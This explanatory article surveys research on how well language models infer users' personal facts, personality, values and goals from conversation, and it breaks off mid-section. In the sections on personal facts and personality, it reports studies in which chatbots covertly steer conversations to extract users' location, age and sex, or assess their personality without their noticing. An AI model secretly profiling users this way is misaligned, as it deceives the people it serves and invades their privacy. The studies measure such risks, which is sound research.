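# How accurately language models infer users' values and goals from conversation

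## What does it mean for a language model to infer a user's values or goals?

Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. To answer well, they need some idea of who is asking. People who ask for a recipe, a contract clause or advice about a divorce rarely describe themselves fully, so the model guesses. It may treat the user as a beginner or an expert, as a parent, as someone in a hurry, or as someone who worries about money. Several assistants also keep notes about the user that carry over into later conversations, so a guess made in one conversation can affect answers months later. Researchers in computer science and psychology have begun to measure how often these guesses are right. Some guesses concern plain facts and others concern what a person wants out of life, and checking them requires very different methods.

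An invented conversation shows the range of values and goals a model might infer. Ruth asks an assistant to help her write a short, friendly resignation letter because she is leaving an insurance company to join a start-up. She wants her last working day to be before the 14th, because her daughter's school play is that evening. She adds that she has a mortgage, so she can't have a gap between the two salaries. The assistant writes the letter and the conversation ends.

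Ruth stated only the resignation, the start-up, the mortgage, the daughter, the play, and what she wanted from the letter and the dates. A model could infer that she is between thirty and fifty, plans ahead, likes plain prose, hopes to stay on good terms with her old employer, wants more freedom than the insurance company gave her, and cares more about family than career. She said none of this, and although some of it is very probably true, the only evidence for the claim about family and career is one evening in her calendar.

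An *attribution* is any claim a model makes or stores about a user, whether or not the user said it. An *inference* is an attribution that goes beyond what the user stated. If Ruth says she has a mortgage but never says she puts family first, a model that records both has made two attributions, and only the second is an inference.

### From facts to values

A fact here is a circumstance that a document or witness could confirm, such as Ruth's age or job. A trait is a fairly stable pattern in how someone behaves, thinks and feels, such as being organised. A preference is which of several options a person would choose or like better, such as the short letter over the long one. A goal is something the person is trying to bring about, from a finished letter tonight to a paid-off house in twenty years. A value is a broad and lasting standard of what matters to a person, such as security or independence,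 that guides many choices.

Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied what a chatbot could infer about people from weeks of casual conversation. In *AI and My Values*, they warn against confusing these categories and add beliefs to the list. A belief is something a person thinks is true. Ruth may believe that start-ups often fail, but we can't infer from this how much she minds the risk.

Inferences about a person get harder to check as they move from facts to values, mainly because less of what they describe can be observed. One payslip is enough to establish where Ruth works. Establishing that she is organised takes many observations, but being organised is largely a matter of behaviour, so colleagues who have sat near her for a year could report on it. A preference also covers options that nobody has offered. Ruth chose the start-up over the insurance company, but her resignation doesn't show whether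 she would have chosen it over a four-day week at the insurance company. Goals add another difficulty, because one act can fit several of them. She may be joining the start-up for the shares, for the work, or to get away from a manager.

Values are harder still to infer because what matters is how a person ranks them. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list of values most of this research uses, describes values as ordered by relative importance, and Schwartz (2022) holds that the trade-off among competing values guides behaviour. Almost any act involves several values, so to establish that Ruth ranks family above career, an observer would need more than one occasion when the two conflicted. Ruth herself may not have a ready answer, since according to Schwartz people seldom notice their values affecting everyday decisions until two of them conflict.

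The order is only rough. Anyone can find out in a minute which of two drafts Ruth likes better, while her conscientiousness would take weeks to observe. People rate one another's behaviour more easily than one another's beliefs and values, according to *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, but friends and relatives can judge values about as well as they judge personality. *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, 2014) compared people's descriptions of themselves with descriptions by others who knew them well, and found median correlations of .47 for values and .51 for personality, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Friends and relatives have years of evidence, though, and an assistant that has helped with one letter is closer to the position of a stranger.

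### Extracting, then concluding

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) divides inference about a user into two steps. The model first extracts facts from the user's messages, then derives something further from those facts. The researchers built a tool that does this with people's own ChatGPT histories. In their example, a woman wants help with a note requesting sick leave. The tool extracts the facts that she asked for the note, offered to send a client handoff the same night, and had woken with a fever again. From these it infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel under pressure to work while ill.

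The model connects the two steps using knowledge about people in general. As Monteiro and colleagues point out, the messages themselves carry little information about the inferred attribute. The model can recover it by drawing on background knowledge of how workplaces run and how attributes are distributed in the population. An inference about Ruth is therefore partly a claim about mothers with mortgages who change jobs, and it may be wrong about her even if it holds for most of them.

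The model can make errors at either step. Suppose Ruth had pasted in a sample letter from the internet, whose writer thanks the company for its support "during my move abroad". A model that mistakes those words for Ruth's own has extracted a false fact, and every conclusion it bases on that fact is unsupported. Carefully rereading the conversation would reveal this error. If the model gets every fact right but draws the wrong conclusion, rereading does not help, because the conversation contains no sentence to check the conclusion against.

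Monteiro and colleagues use *memory* for extracted facts and *inference* for what a system concludes from them. A designer can preserve this distinction by storing the two separately and linking each inference to the messages behind it, as their tool does. Otherwise, "has a daughter" and "puts family first" can appear in the same list with nothing to mark the second as a guess. The tool sorts inferences into identity, psychological traits, interests, behavioural patterns, relationships and goals. It has no separate category for values, and a claim like "puts family first" could fit several of the existing ones. The tool shows only what a system of this type could infer, and commercial assistants may form and keep different inferences.

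The W. W. Norton chapter's psychological account of how people judge each other adds a condition that comes before both steps. To be judged accurately, a person must first do something relevant to the trait in question. The judge must then be in a position to observe that behaviour, notice it and interpret it correctly. A more capable model will notice more and interpret it better, but it cannot observe behaviour that never occurred. Ruth's dates let her both see the play and take the job. She never gave up one for the other in the conversation, so the model has no evidence of whether family or career matters more to her.

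### The Big Five and the Schwartz values

Most studies that test models on traits and values borrow their categories from psychology, where two schemes dominate.

The Big Five are a standard set of personality traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (self-control and orderliness), extraversion (energy and sociability), agreeableness (the tendency to help and cooperate), and neuroticism (the tendency to become distressed). Some researchers score neuroticism in reverse and call it emotional stability.

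Traits describe what people tend to do, whereas values describe what they would like to do or be. Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi use creativity as an example in *Personality Traits and Personal Values*. A person has the trait only if she regularly thinks up new things, but she can value creativity without ever acting on it. They pooled 60 studies and found that the links between the Big Five traits and the Schwartz values make sense but are generally not large. A model that infers that Ruth is high in openness, and from this that she values independence, is making a second guess based on the first.

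*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) repeats Schwartz's definition of a basic value as a goal that holds across situations, varies in importance, and serves as a guiding principle in the life of a person or group. This definition uses "goal" more loosely than the definitions above, where a goal is something a person could reach and then stop pursuing. Schwartz's original list has ten values.

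| Value | What it is about | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently, exploring, creating | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
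| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

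The table lists the values in order around a circle, so universalism, the last, is next to self-direction, the first. Conformity and tradition share a single wedge. Neighbouring values have compatible motives. For example, someone who values self-direction highly tends to value stimulation too, because both involve a liking for novelty. Values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz notes that people do pursue opposed values, but through different acts at different times.

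In Ruth's conversation, the start-up suggests self-direction or stimulation, and the mortgage suggests security, which is opposite them on the circle. "Family matters more than career" would put benevolence above achievement, which are also opposed. None of these positions is the correct one for her to hold. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) stages conversations around the conflict between self-direction and security and treats the two as equally desirable, so a model has no safe default when the evidence runs out.

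The word "family" can refer to more than one value. One item in Schwartz's older questionnaire concerns family security, the safety of loved ones. Schwartz and colleagues observe that it mostly measures personal security but also reflects the care that belongs to benevolence. These two values could lead Ruth to different choices, since caring for her daughter means being in the audience on the 14th, while her daughter's security might depend on Ruth staying at the insurance company.

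The number of values is a matter of convenience. Schwartz thinks of the circle of values as continuous, and wrote in 1992 that his divisions of it were arbitrary. The 2012 version has 19 values and splits security, for example, into personal and societal security. In Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for a stable society predicted negative views of immigration, but concern for one's own safety did not. A model could therefore correctly infer that Ruth values security but be wrong about which kind, and its answer would be marked correct in a study with ten categories but not in one with 19.

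Psychologists measure all of this with questionnaires. The current one for the 19 values has 57 items, three for each value. Because values are priorities, each rating matters relative to the person's other ratings. Some people rate everything as important, so researchers usually correct for this before comparing people.

### Five standards of truth

To say that a model was right about Ruth, a researcher needs something to hold its attribution against. Studies use five different things.

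The most common way to check a model's inference is *self-report*, in which the user fills in a questionnaire and the researcher compares the model's estimate with the user's answers. This is inexpensive, and users know a good deal about themselves. But they may answer as the people they would like to be, and if Schwartz is right that values mostly influence people without their noticing, they are also partly guessing.

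*Later choices* test whether the attribution predicts what the person does later, which is close to what an assistant needs to know. But choices have many causes. A woman who works through her daughter's birthday may care about her career above everything, or she may be afraid of missing a mortgage payment.

A *planted persona* removes the uncertainty about what the user's values are. The experimenter writes a character with fixed values, has a language model or an actor play it, and checks whether the model under test recovers those values. Liscio and colleagues instructed one model, Gemma 4 31B, to play users who press for a given value, but they tested whether the assistant would give way, not whether it could identify the value. Scripted users may not resemble real ones, who do not set out to display a value and often bring up nothing relevant.

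*Endorsement* means showing the user the attribution and asking whether it fits. Monteiro and colleagues had participants rate the accuracy of each inference on a five-point scale. Yun and colleagues set a harder test. Their 20 participants chatted for a month in summer 2025 with a bot running on Claude Sonnet 4. Each participant then saw two charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire and one inferred by AI from the chats, without being told which was which. Five preferred the AI's chart, so endorsement and self-report can give different results for the same person. Endorsement can also be misleading because people readily accept descriptions that are flattering or vague.

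Under the *textual support* standard, a third party, human or machine, reads the conversation and decides whether it justifies the attribution, without consulting the user. This is the only standard that separates a well-founded claim from a lucky one, but it depends on judges who can share a prejudice. The W. W. Norton chapter describes an experiment in which people watched a stranger on video for five to 30 minutes and then described the stranger's personality. Agreement among the judges barely changed with longer viewing (from .24 to .26), while agreement with the stranger's self-description rose from .21 to .27. The chapter attributes the early agreement to shared stereotypes, which the judges began to drop as they watched more. Readers also often disagree about which value a sentence expresses, and Liscio and colleagues call such labelling inherently subjective and noisy.

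The attribution "family matters more to you than career" can be right by some of the five standards and wrong or unsupported by others. Ruth rates benevolence well above achievement on her questionnaire, so the attribution is right by self-report. She also agrees with the sentence when she is shown it. Six months later, the start-up schedules a product launch for the weekend of a family wedding, and she goes to the launch. Judged by that choice, the attribution is wrong, or at least doubtful. A third party who reads the original conversation finds a date to avoid but nothing that ranks family against career, and so marks the attribution unsupported. If Ruth had been a character in an experiment, whether the attribution was right would depend on her script, which the model never saw.

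These verdicts are compatible because they judge the inference by different standards. Self-report and endorsement concern how Ruth sees herself, later choices concern what she does, and textual support concerns what the conversation justified the model in saying at the time. An assistant that tells her "you said your family comes first" is making a claim about the conversation, which is false if she never said so, even if her questionnaire shows that she puts family first.

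Psychologists who study how people judge others faced the same problem earlier. They used several standards together and trusted a judgment more when the standards agreed. The meta-analysis *An other perspective on personality*, which covers 44,178 people, assessed observers by their agreement with one another, their match with self-ratings, and how well they predicted behaviour. Studies of language models more often rely on one standard, so readers first need to know which standard an accuracy figure is based on.

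### The measures

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right, and it means little without knowing what guessing would score. Suppose a model must predict whether each of 100 users ranks family or career higher. Random guessing would get about 50 right. But if 70 of the users put family first, a program that always answers "family" would get 70 right without using the conversations at all, and a model that gets 74 right beats it by only four users. If the task is instead to pick a user's top value out of ten, random guessing would score about 10%, so 40% could be a better result than 74% on the first task.

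*Correlation*, written *r*, measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If four users rate the importance of security at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model estimates 3, 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every estimate is two points too high. Correlation is high when the estimates put users in the right order, even if they are all off by the same amount. The W. W. Norton chapter calculates that if half of all people are high on a trait and half are low, a judge with an *r* of .30 places 65 in 100 correctly. By the same arithmetic, the .47 that Dobewall and colleagues found for values comes to about 74 in 100.

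Measured accuracy also depends on what the researcher correlates. Correlating the model's estimates of a single value with users' own scores, across many users, tests whether the model can tell those users apart. A researcher can also take a single user and compare the model's ranking of all ten values with hers. This second method is more lenient because people resemble each other. Most rank benevolence high and power low, so a model that gave every user the same average profile would score fairly well. Psychologists call knowledge of the average person normative accuracy and distinguish it from distinctive accuracy, the ability to see how one person differs from the rest.

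*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two judges beyond what chance would produce. Say two readers check 100 attributions for textual support. Each marks 80 as supported, and they give the same verdict on 84. That sounds good. But two readers who each said "supported" at random 80% of the time would agree on 68 of the 100 anyway (64 where both say yes, 4 where both say no). Kappa divides the agreement gained over chance by the most that could have been gained:

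kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, so these readers got halfway.

*Precision* and *recall* apply when a model produces a list. Suppose Ruth has ten goals that bear on her job change, and the model lists eight goals, six of which are really hers. Precision is the share of the model's list that is correct, 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of her goals that the model found, 6 out of 10, or 60%. There is a tradeoff between the two. A model that names only the finished letter has 100% precision but 10% recall, while one that names every goal a person could have has 100% recall but very low precision. Many studies combine the two into their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 0.67 here. F1 is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't show whether a model tends to miss goals or make them up, and these errors do different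 kinds of damage.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Of 100 claims that a model makes with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. If only 60 are right, the model is overconfident by 20 points. Monteiro and colleagues' tool attached 78% confidence to its claim about working while ill, but checking whether that figure is well calibrated would require counting how many of many claims at about that level were right. A common summary measure groups claims by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. If 40 of 50 claims at 90% confidence are right, the gap is ten points. If 30 of another 50 at 60% are right, there is no gap, and the average error across the two groups is five points. A model can be well calibrated without any insight into the individual. If 70% of parents who change jobs put family first, a model that tells each of them "family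 first, 70% sure" is perfectly calibrated, even though it does not distinguish Ruth from the others.

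## How accurately do models infer personal facts and personality from conversation?

Guesses about personal facts are the easiest inferences to check, and language models were already good at them in 2023. For *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. They read the profiles and labeled what they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then asked nine models to guess these attributes from the comments. GPT-4 did best, matching the researchers' label 85.5% of the time with its first guess and 95.2% of the time with one of its first three.

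Some of these guesses relied on slight clues. In one example, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 guesses Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. The researchers could see the forum names and use a search engine for hard cases, while the models saw only the comments. GPT-4 got 97.8% of the labels right for sex, 91.5% for relationship status, 86.2% for location and 78.3% for age, but only 62.5% for income. When the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes place names and other identifying words, GPT-4 still got about 55% of the locations right.

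These percentages apply only where the comments contained a clue. The 520 profiles and eight attributes gave 4,160 possible labels. Staab and colleagues could assign 1,184, and they tested the models on the 1,066 they felt reasonably sure of, about a quarter of the total. Nobody knows how accurate guesses would have been for the other three-quarters, and an assistant that fills in a complete profile of every user would have to guess there too. The researchers also picked forums where people were likely to reveal these attributes.

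The researchers judged GPT-4's guesses against their own reading of the text, so the test measured whether the text supported each guess. If a married man wrote as though he were single, and both the researchers and GPT-4 took him for single, the guess counted as correct.

Staab and colleagues also tested a chatbot that secretly steered conversations to learn each user's location, age and sex. Testing it on real people would have raised ethical problems, so GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed right 59.2% of the time (60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex). Real users don't usually hide such facts, so these results may understate what a chatbot could learn from them.

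All nine models in the study are now old. Accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest, so a current model would probably beat 85.5% on the same profiles. It still couldn't infer facts that the text gives no clue to. Ruth's conversation reveals that she works in insurance but not where she was born, so any birthplace a model gave would be made up.

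### How the chatbot's role changes the result

The clearest test of how much a model can learn about someone's personality from a chat is *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024). In February 2024, the researchers recruited 600 people in the United States, of whom 566 finished the study and passed its attention checks. Each participant sent 15 messages to a chatbot running on GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), which replied to each one. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about. Afterwards, they filled in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire.

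The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots. The "assessment" bot had instructions to work out the user's Big Five traits through natural conversation, without letting the user notice. The "acquaintance" bot had instructions to get to know the user as if they had just met and get a sense of their character. The "assistant" bot had only the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." Half of the participants with each bot were told to chat as they would with a new acquaintance, and the other half to use it as they normally would something like ChatGPT, which made six groups of about 94 people each. GPT-4 then read each transcript and rated the user from 1 to 5 on every trait. The researchers averaged three such ratings for each trait and correlated the averages with the questionnaire scores.

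| Chatbot's role | Mean *r*, users told to converse | Mean *r*, users free to do as they liked | Mean *r* overall | Users on the correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | .438 | .448 | .443 | 65% |
| Acquaintance | .248 | .188 | .218 | 57% |
| Assistant | .126 | .109 | .117 | 54% |

The last column converts the correlation into something easier to picture. Suppose a model only has to decide whether a user belongs to the more extraverted half of people or the less extraverted half. If the model's estimates and the users' own scores together follow a normal distribution (the bell curve, extended to two scores at once), the share of users it places correctly is

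share correct = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

By a standard result, the chance that two such scores both lie above their medians is 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π. The chance that both lie below is the same, and adding the two gives the formula. A correlation of 0 gives 50%, or chance, and a correlation of 1 gives 100%. For the assessment bot, 1/2 + arcsin(.443)/π is 0.646, so the model would place about 65 of 100 users correctly.

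The arcsine formula gives lower figures than the rule in the W. W. Norton chapter. For a correlation of .30, the formula gives 60 correct placements in 100 and the rule gives 65. The rule suits traits that divide people into two groups, high and low. Big Five scores vary by degree, and many people score close to the median, where a small error puts them on the wrong side. Under the formula, the correlations that Dobewall and colleagues found for people who knew each other well convert to 67 correct placements in 100 for personality and 66 for values. The rule would give 74 for values.

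By this measure, a bot that spent 15 messages trying to assess users' personalities was nearly as accurate as friends and relatives. The plain assistant, the closest of the three to the tool most people use, would place four more users in 100 correctly than would be expected by chance. This small advantage is uncertain for any one trait, because nine of the ten correlations in the assistant groups (five traits, two kinds of instruction to users) had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. Agreeableness was the only trait to pass the researchers' more lenient, one-sided test under both kinds of instruction.

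These percentages also assume that someone has corrected the model's ratings for a constant error. GPT-4 rated users lower than they rated themselves on every trait, by an average of about one and a half points on the five-point scale for neuroticism, over one point for extraversion and less than half a point for openness. A shift like this doesn't affect correlation. But an assistant that used these ratings uncorrected would treat most users as calmer and less outgoing than they consider themselves.

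What participants were told made no significant difference, so the large effect came from the bot's behaviour. Participants found the assessment bot about as pleasant and natural to talk to as the acquaintance bot. A company could therefore build a chatbot that probes for personality without putting users off.

Peters and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound. Their prompts were simple, the chats were short, and people who bring a real problem to an assistant may reveal more than people paid to try one out.

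### Real chat logs and the "61%" headline

In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations that 668 people had held for their own reasons, about 93 per person. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, training it further on examples with correct answers so that it could sort users into one of three classes on each trait. The trained models beat random guessing "in multiple cases", which implies that in others they did not. The researchers highlight extraversion, where chats about relationships and personal reflection raised accuracy by 44% relative to the baseline.

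The word "relative" matters here. If the baseline were one in three, a 44% relative improvement would bring accuracy to 48%, not to 77%.

Desmarais reported a different number in the Euronews article *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, writing that the model detected personality traits with "up to 61 % accuracy". The article doesn't mention that there were three classes or what guessing would have scored, so a reader who assumes two classes will compare 61% with 50% and find it unimpressive. With three classes of equal size, guessing would score 33%, and 61% would be a large improvement. But if 60% of the participants fell into the same class, always naming that class would be almost as accurate.

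Classes in this kind of research can be lopsided. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, asked GPT-4 and four small open models whether a trait was present or absent in essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. Of the 14,221 Reddit texts, 11,709 were labeled "absent" for conscientiousness, so always answering "absent" would have scored 82%. They concluded that no model was consistently reliable, and that overall accuracy hid how differently the models did on the two classes.

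The 61% figure is also the highest of several results. Desmarais reports that the model did well on agreeableness and emotional stability, did poorly on conscientiousness, and did better with longer chat histories. More importantly, the study measured how well a classifier trained for the task can infer personality from chat logs, not what ChatGPT itself infers about its users.

### The same interviews, from near zero to .72

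A research group at Kent State University has tested models on interviews with 555 American adults, including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, and first-year students. The participants talked for about 15 minutes, first about the previous day and then about difficult and happy events and how they coped. Of these participants, 518 had completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire.

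*Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) tests three approaches: asking GPT-4.1 mini for ratings, fine-tuning smaller models, and running a regression on numerical summaries of the transcripts. All the correlations were below .26. GPT-4.1 mini did best on conscientiousness, at .25, which corresponds to placing 58 users in 100 on the correct side of the median. Asking it to reason step by step barely helped.

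Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, also tested GPT-5 mini and two open models, and sorted the scores into low, moderate and high categories. The models chose the right category between 23% and 49% of the time, and kappa was at most .11. They put too many people in the moderate and high categories. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini the same transcripts three times, its ratings hardly changed, and its conscientiousness ratings agreed perfectly between runs. A model can therefore repeat the same wrong answer, so consistent ratings don't show that it is accurate.

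In the newest study of these interviews, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (October 2026), Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues reported that GPT-5 mini still did badly when simply asked for ratings. Its best correlation was .158, for conscientiousness, and its correlation for extraversion was slightly negative. But they also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest, about 100 people. In the better of two runs, the correlation reached .718 for conscientiousness, which puts about 75 users in 100 on the correct side of the median, and .631 for agreeableness. These exceed the limit of .26 from the year before, though the correlation for openness stayed below zero in both runs.

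The high figures may be inflated because the participants came from five separate studies that asked partly different questions. A fine-tuned model could learn to recognise a firefighter or a student and answer with the average for that group, which would raise the correlation without any insight into the individual. One of the paper's results fits this explanation. A simpler regression reached .58 for conscientiousness when trained on only 82 people, but .48 when trained on 414. More data should help a method that detects subtle differences between people, but it adds little once a method can tell the groups apart. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that the figure fell because they had not tuned the regression's settings. Testing the models within a single group would help to decide between the two explanations.

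### Guided chats and diaries

Other studies from 2026 found better agreement without special training. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people each hold 20 short chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every chat began with a question designed to bring out one trait. For conscientiousness, one question was about something important the person had to get done that week and how it went. A separate model then read all 20 transcripts and scored the person. Correlations with a 50-item questionnaire ranged from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion and averaged .46, almost the same as for Peters and colleagues' assessment bot.

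Matšenas and colleagues had hoped for 100 participants but had only 33. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of .46 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about .14 to .69. The researchers also call the two methods statistically equivalent for three of the traits because the average scores did not differ significantly. But with so few people, a real difference could easily go undetected, as they acknowledge for conscientiousness.

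*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claims for prompted models. Seven commercial models scored people on the Big Five, using recordings of them saying whatever passed through their minds and short daily video diaries. Agreement with self-report was comparable to or better than several established benchmarks, including the usual agreement between people's self-ratings and ratings by others who know them. Averaging all the models' scores gave the best agreement. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health, so the evidence doesn't rest on self-description alone.

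*Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the University of Michigan's press release for the study, opens with the suggestion that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. The university later notes that the researchers did not test the models against friends or family. The comparison relies on figures from other studies with other participants. The Michigan study had a little over 160 participants.

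Most of the same team later described the diary method in more detail in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026). For two to three weeks, 108 people recorded a daily diary of about one minute. They were asked to describe the day's most significant event, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated psychological problems such as anxiety, low mood and impulsiveness, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The average correlation with the participants' own daily reports was .42, equivalent to placing about 64 people in 100 on the correct side of the median. The ratings were less accurate at tracking how one person changed from day to day, with an average correlation of .28. These figures are for symptoms, so they are only a rough guide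 to accuracy on the Big Five.

### Why the results differ so much

Models infer personality much more accurately from text that reveals more about the person. When Peters and colleagues changed only the bot's role, keeping the model, the number of messages and the questionnaire the same, the mean correlation rose from .117 to .443. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, 2026) reports a similar effect in written answers. Writing prompts designed to bring out a trait worked better than generic ones because people then wrote more that was relevant to it. The Kent State interviews may have revealed less about the speakers, since a firefighter's account of a frightening call is largely about the fire. A diary entry on how someone behaved and felt that day is closer to what a personality questionnaire asks. Facebook posts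 seem to fall in between. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), Peters and Matz found an average correlation of .29 when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read people's status updates.

More text seems to improve accuracy only up to a point. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) cut the interviews to different lengths. With only the first 100 words, most correlations were below .06. With 1,000 words, they rose to about .22 for agreeableness and .21 for conscientiousness, and the full interviews, which averaged 2,955 words, brought no further gain in that comparison. The diaries in Ringwald and colleagues' study came to only about 1,800 words per person, but they covered about 15 days, and behaviour that recurs over two weeks is better evidence of a trait than a long account of a single event.

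Training explains the gap between the lowest and highest results on the Kent State interviews, regardless of exactly what the trained models learned. An assistant that forms an impression of a user in passing is closer to the prompted models, because it has not been trained on hundreds of transcripts paired with questionnaire scores. But Wright and colleagues' results show that prompting can work. They averaged several models, which cancels out some of each model's errors, and asked the models to answer the questionnaire as the speaker would. The Kent State group instead asked models to rate the speaker, and mostly used small, cheap models. For one paper, they also removed punctuation and common words from the transcripts, which may have removed "not", since standard lists of common words include it. That can't be the main problem, because the prompted model in the October 2026 study still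 did badly with transcripts left in conversational form. No study has run both methods on the same texts, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

The measure used as ground truth also affects the results. The Kent State questionnaire has only two items per trait, and short questionnaires are noisy. If a questionnaire has reliability *α* (the share of variation in its scores that is not noise), even a model that knew everyone's true trait level could reach a correlation of only √*α*. In the October 2026 study, *α* was .693 for conscientiousness and .429 for openness, which gives ceilings of .83 and .65. Noise therefore lowers all the correlations, but it can't explain the prompted model's poor results, because dividing GPT-5 mini's .158 by .83 raises it only to .19. The diary study's measure had an advantage because participants reported on the same days that their diaries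 described.

Models do best when they are judged against what a reader can see in the text. Chawota reports an average correlation of .83 when researchers trained models to predict direct evaluations of people's written answers. Staab and colleagues' figure of 85.5% for personal facts also measured agreement with readers. Agreement with what people report about themselves is usually much lower, and in the plain assistant setting it was close to chance.

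## How well do models work out a user's preferences and goals?

When people choose one draft over another, turn down a suggestion or ask a follow-up question, they give a model evidence of what they want. Preferences and goals might therefore be easier to infer than personality, since a plain request for help reveals very little about personality. But the less directly a request relates to the goal behind it, the less a model can learn about that goal from the request.

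### Three levels of goal

Ruth's conversation involves goals at three levels. The purpose of her request is to get a short, friendly resignation letter with the right dates. Her larger project is to change jobs without a gap in salary. Her long-term aim might be to earn enough from the start-up's shares to pay off her house early, or to do work that interests her more. She stated the purpose and explained most of the project along the way, but she said nothing about the aim.

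The assistant could write a good letter without inferring why Ruth was leaving, because the letter would be the same whatever her reason. Her aim matters once she asks for advice. If the start-up lets her choose between two jobs, an assistant that infers the purpose and the project correctly but gets the aim wrong could recommend the wrong job.

### Inferring a goal with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, describes how an ideal observer would work out a hidden goal. The observer starts with a list of candidate goals and gives each one a *prior*, the probability that the user has that goal before any evidence comes in. When the user says or does something, the observer estimates how likely she would be to say or do it if she had each goal. This probability is the *likelihood*. The rule is

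P(goal | evidence) = P(evidence | goal) × P(goal) / P(evidence)

The observer multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The new probabilities become the priors for the next piece of evidence.

*Where and What* (2026) applies this method to conversational recommendations and describes it as reversing the user's decision-making. The method works with what users say as well as what they choose. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), a flight-booking agent represents a user's preferences as weights on features such as airline and price, and updates its estimate of those weights after each thing the user says.

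Suppose Ruth's long-term aim is either interesting work or money. (The numbers here are invented.) Of the people who leave an insurance company for a start-up, 60% mainly want interesting work and 40% mainly want money, so those are the priors. Ruth then asks the assistant how the start-up's share options will be taxed. The chance of asking this is 60% for someone who mainly wants money and 30% for someone who mainly wants interesting work.

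- Interesting work: 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18
- Money: 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24

Dividing each by their sum, 0.42, gives 43% for interesting work and 57% for money. Next, the start-up offers Ruth either a sales job with more shares or a design job with fewer, and she chooses the design job. Someone who mainly wants interesting work would choose the design job 80% of the time, and someone who mainly wants money would choose it 20% of the time.

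| | Interesting work | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 60% | 40% |
| After the question about tax | 43% | 57% |
| After the choice of job | 75% | 25% |

Evidence should change the probabilities only if it is more likely under one goal than another. Ruth would want a friendly letter whichever goal she had, so that request shouldn't change them, and neither should ten more like it. Her choice of job changed them more than her question did because she gave up shares to make it. The ideal observer also keeps the less likely goal on the list, since it still has a one in four chance of being right. But the calculation can't find a goal that was never listed, so both percentages are misleading if Ruth is really leaving to get away from her manager.

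### How far models fall short of the ideal

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared models with an ideal observer of this kind. The researchers simulated 624 users booking flights. Each user had fixed preferences, hidden from the model, about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the user wanted. After every round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

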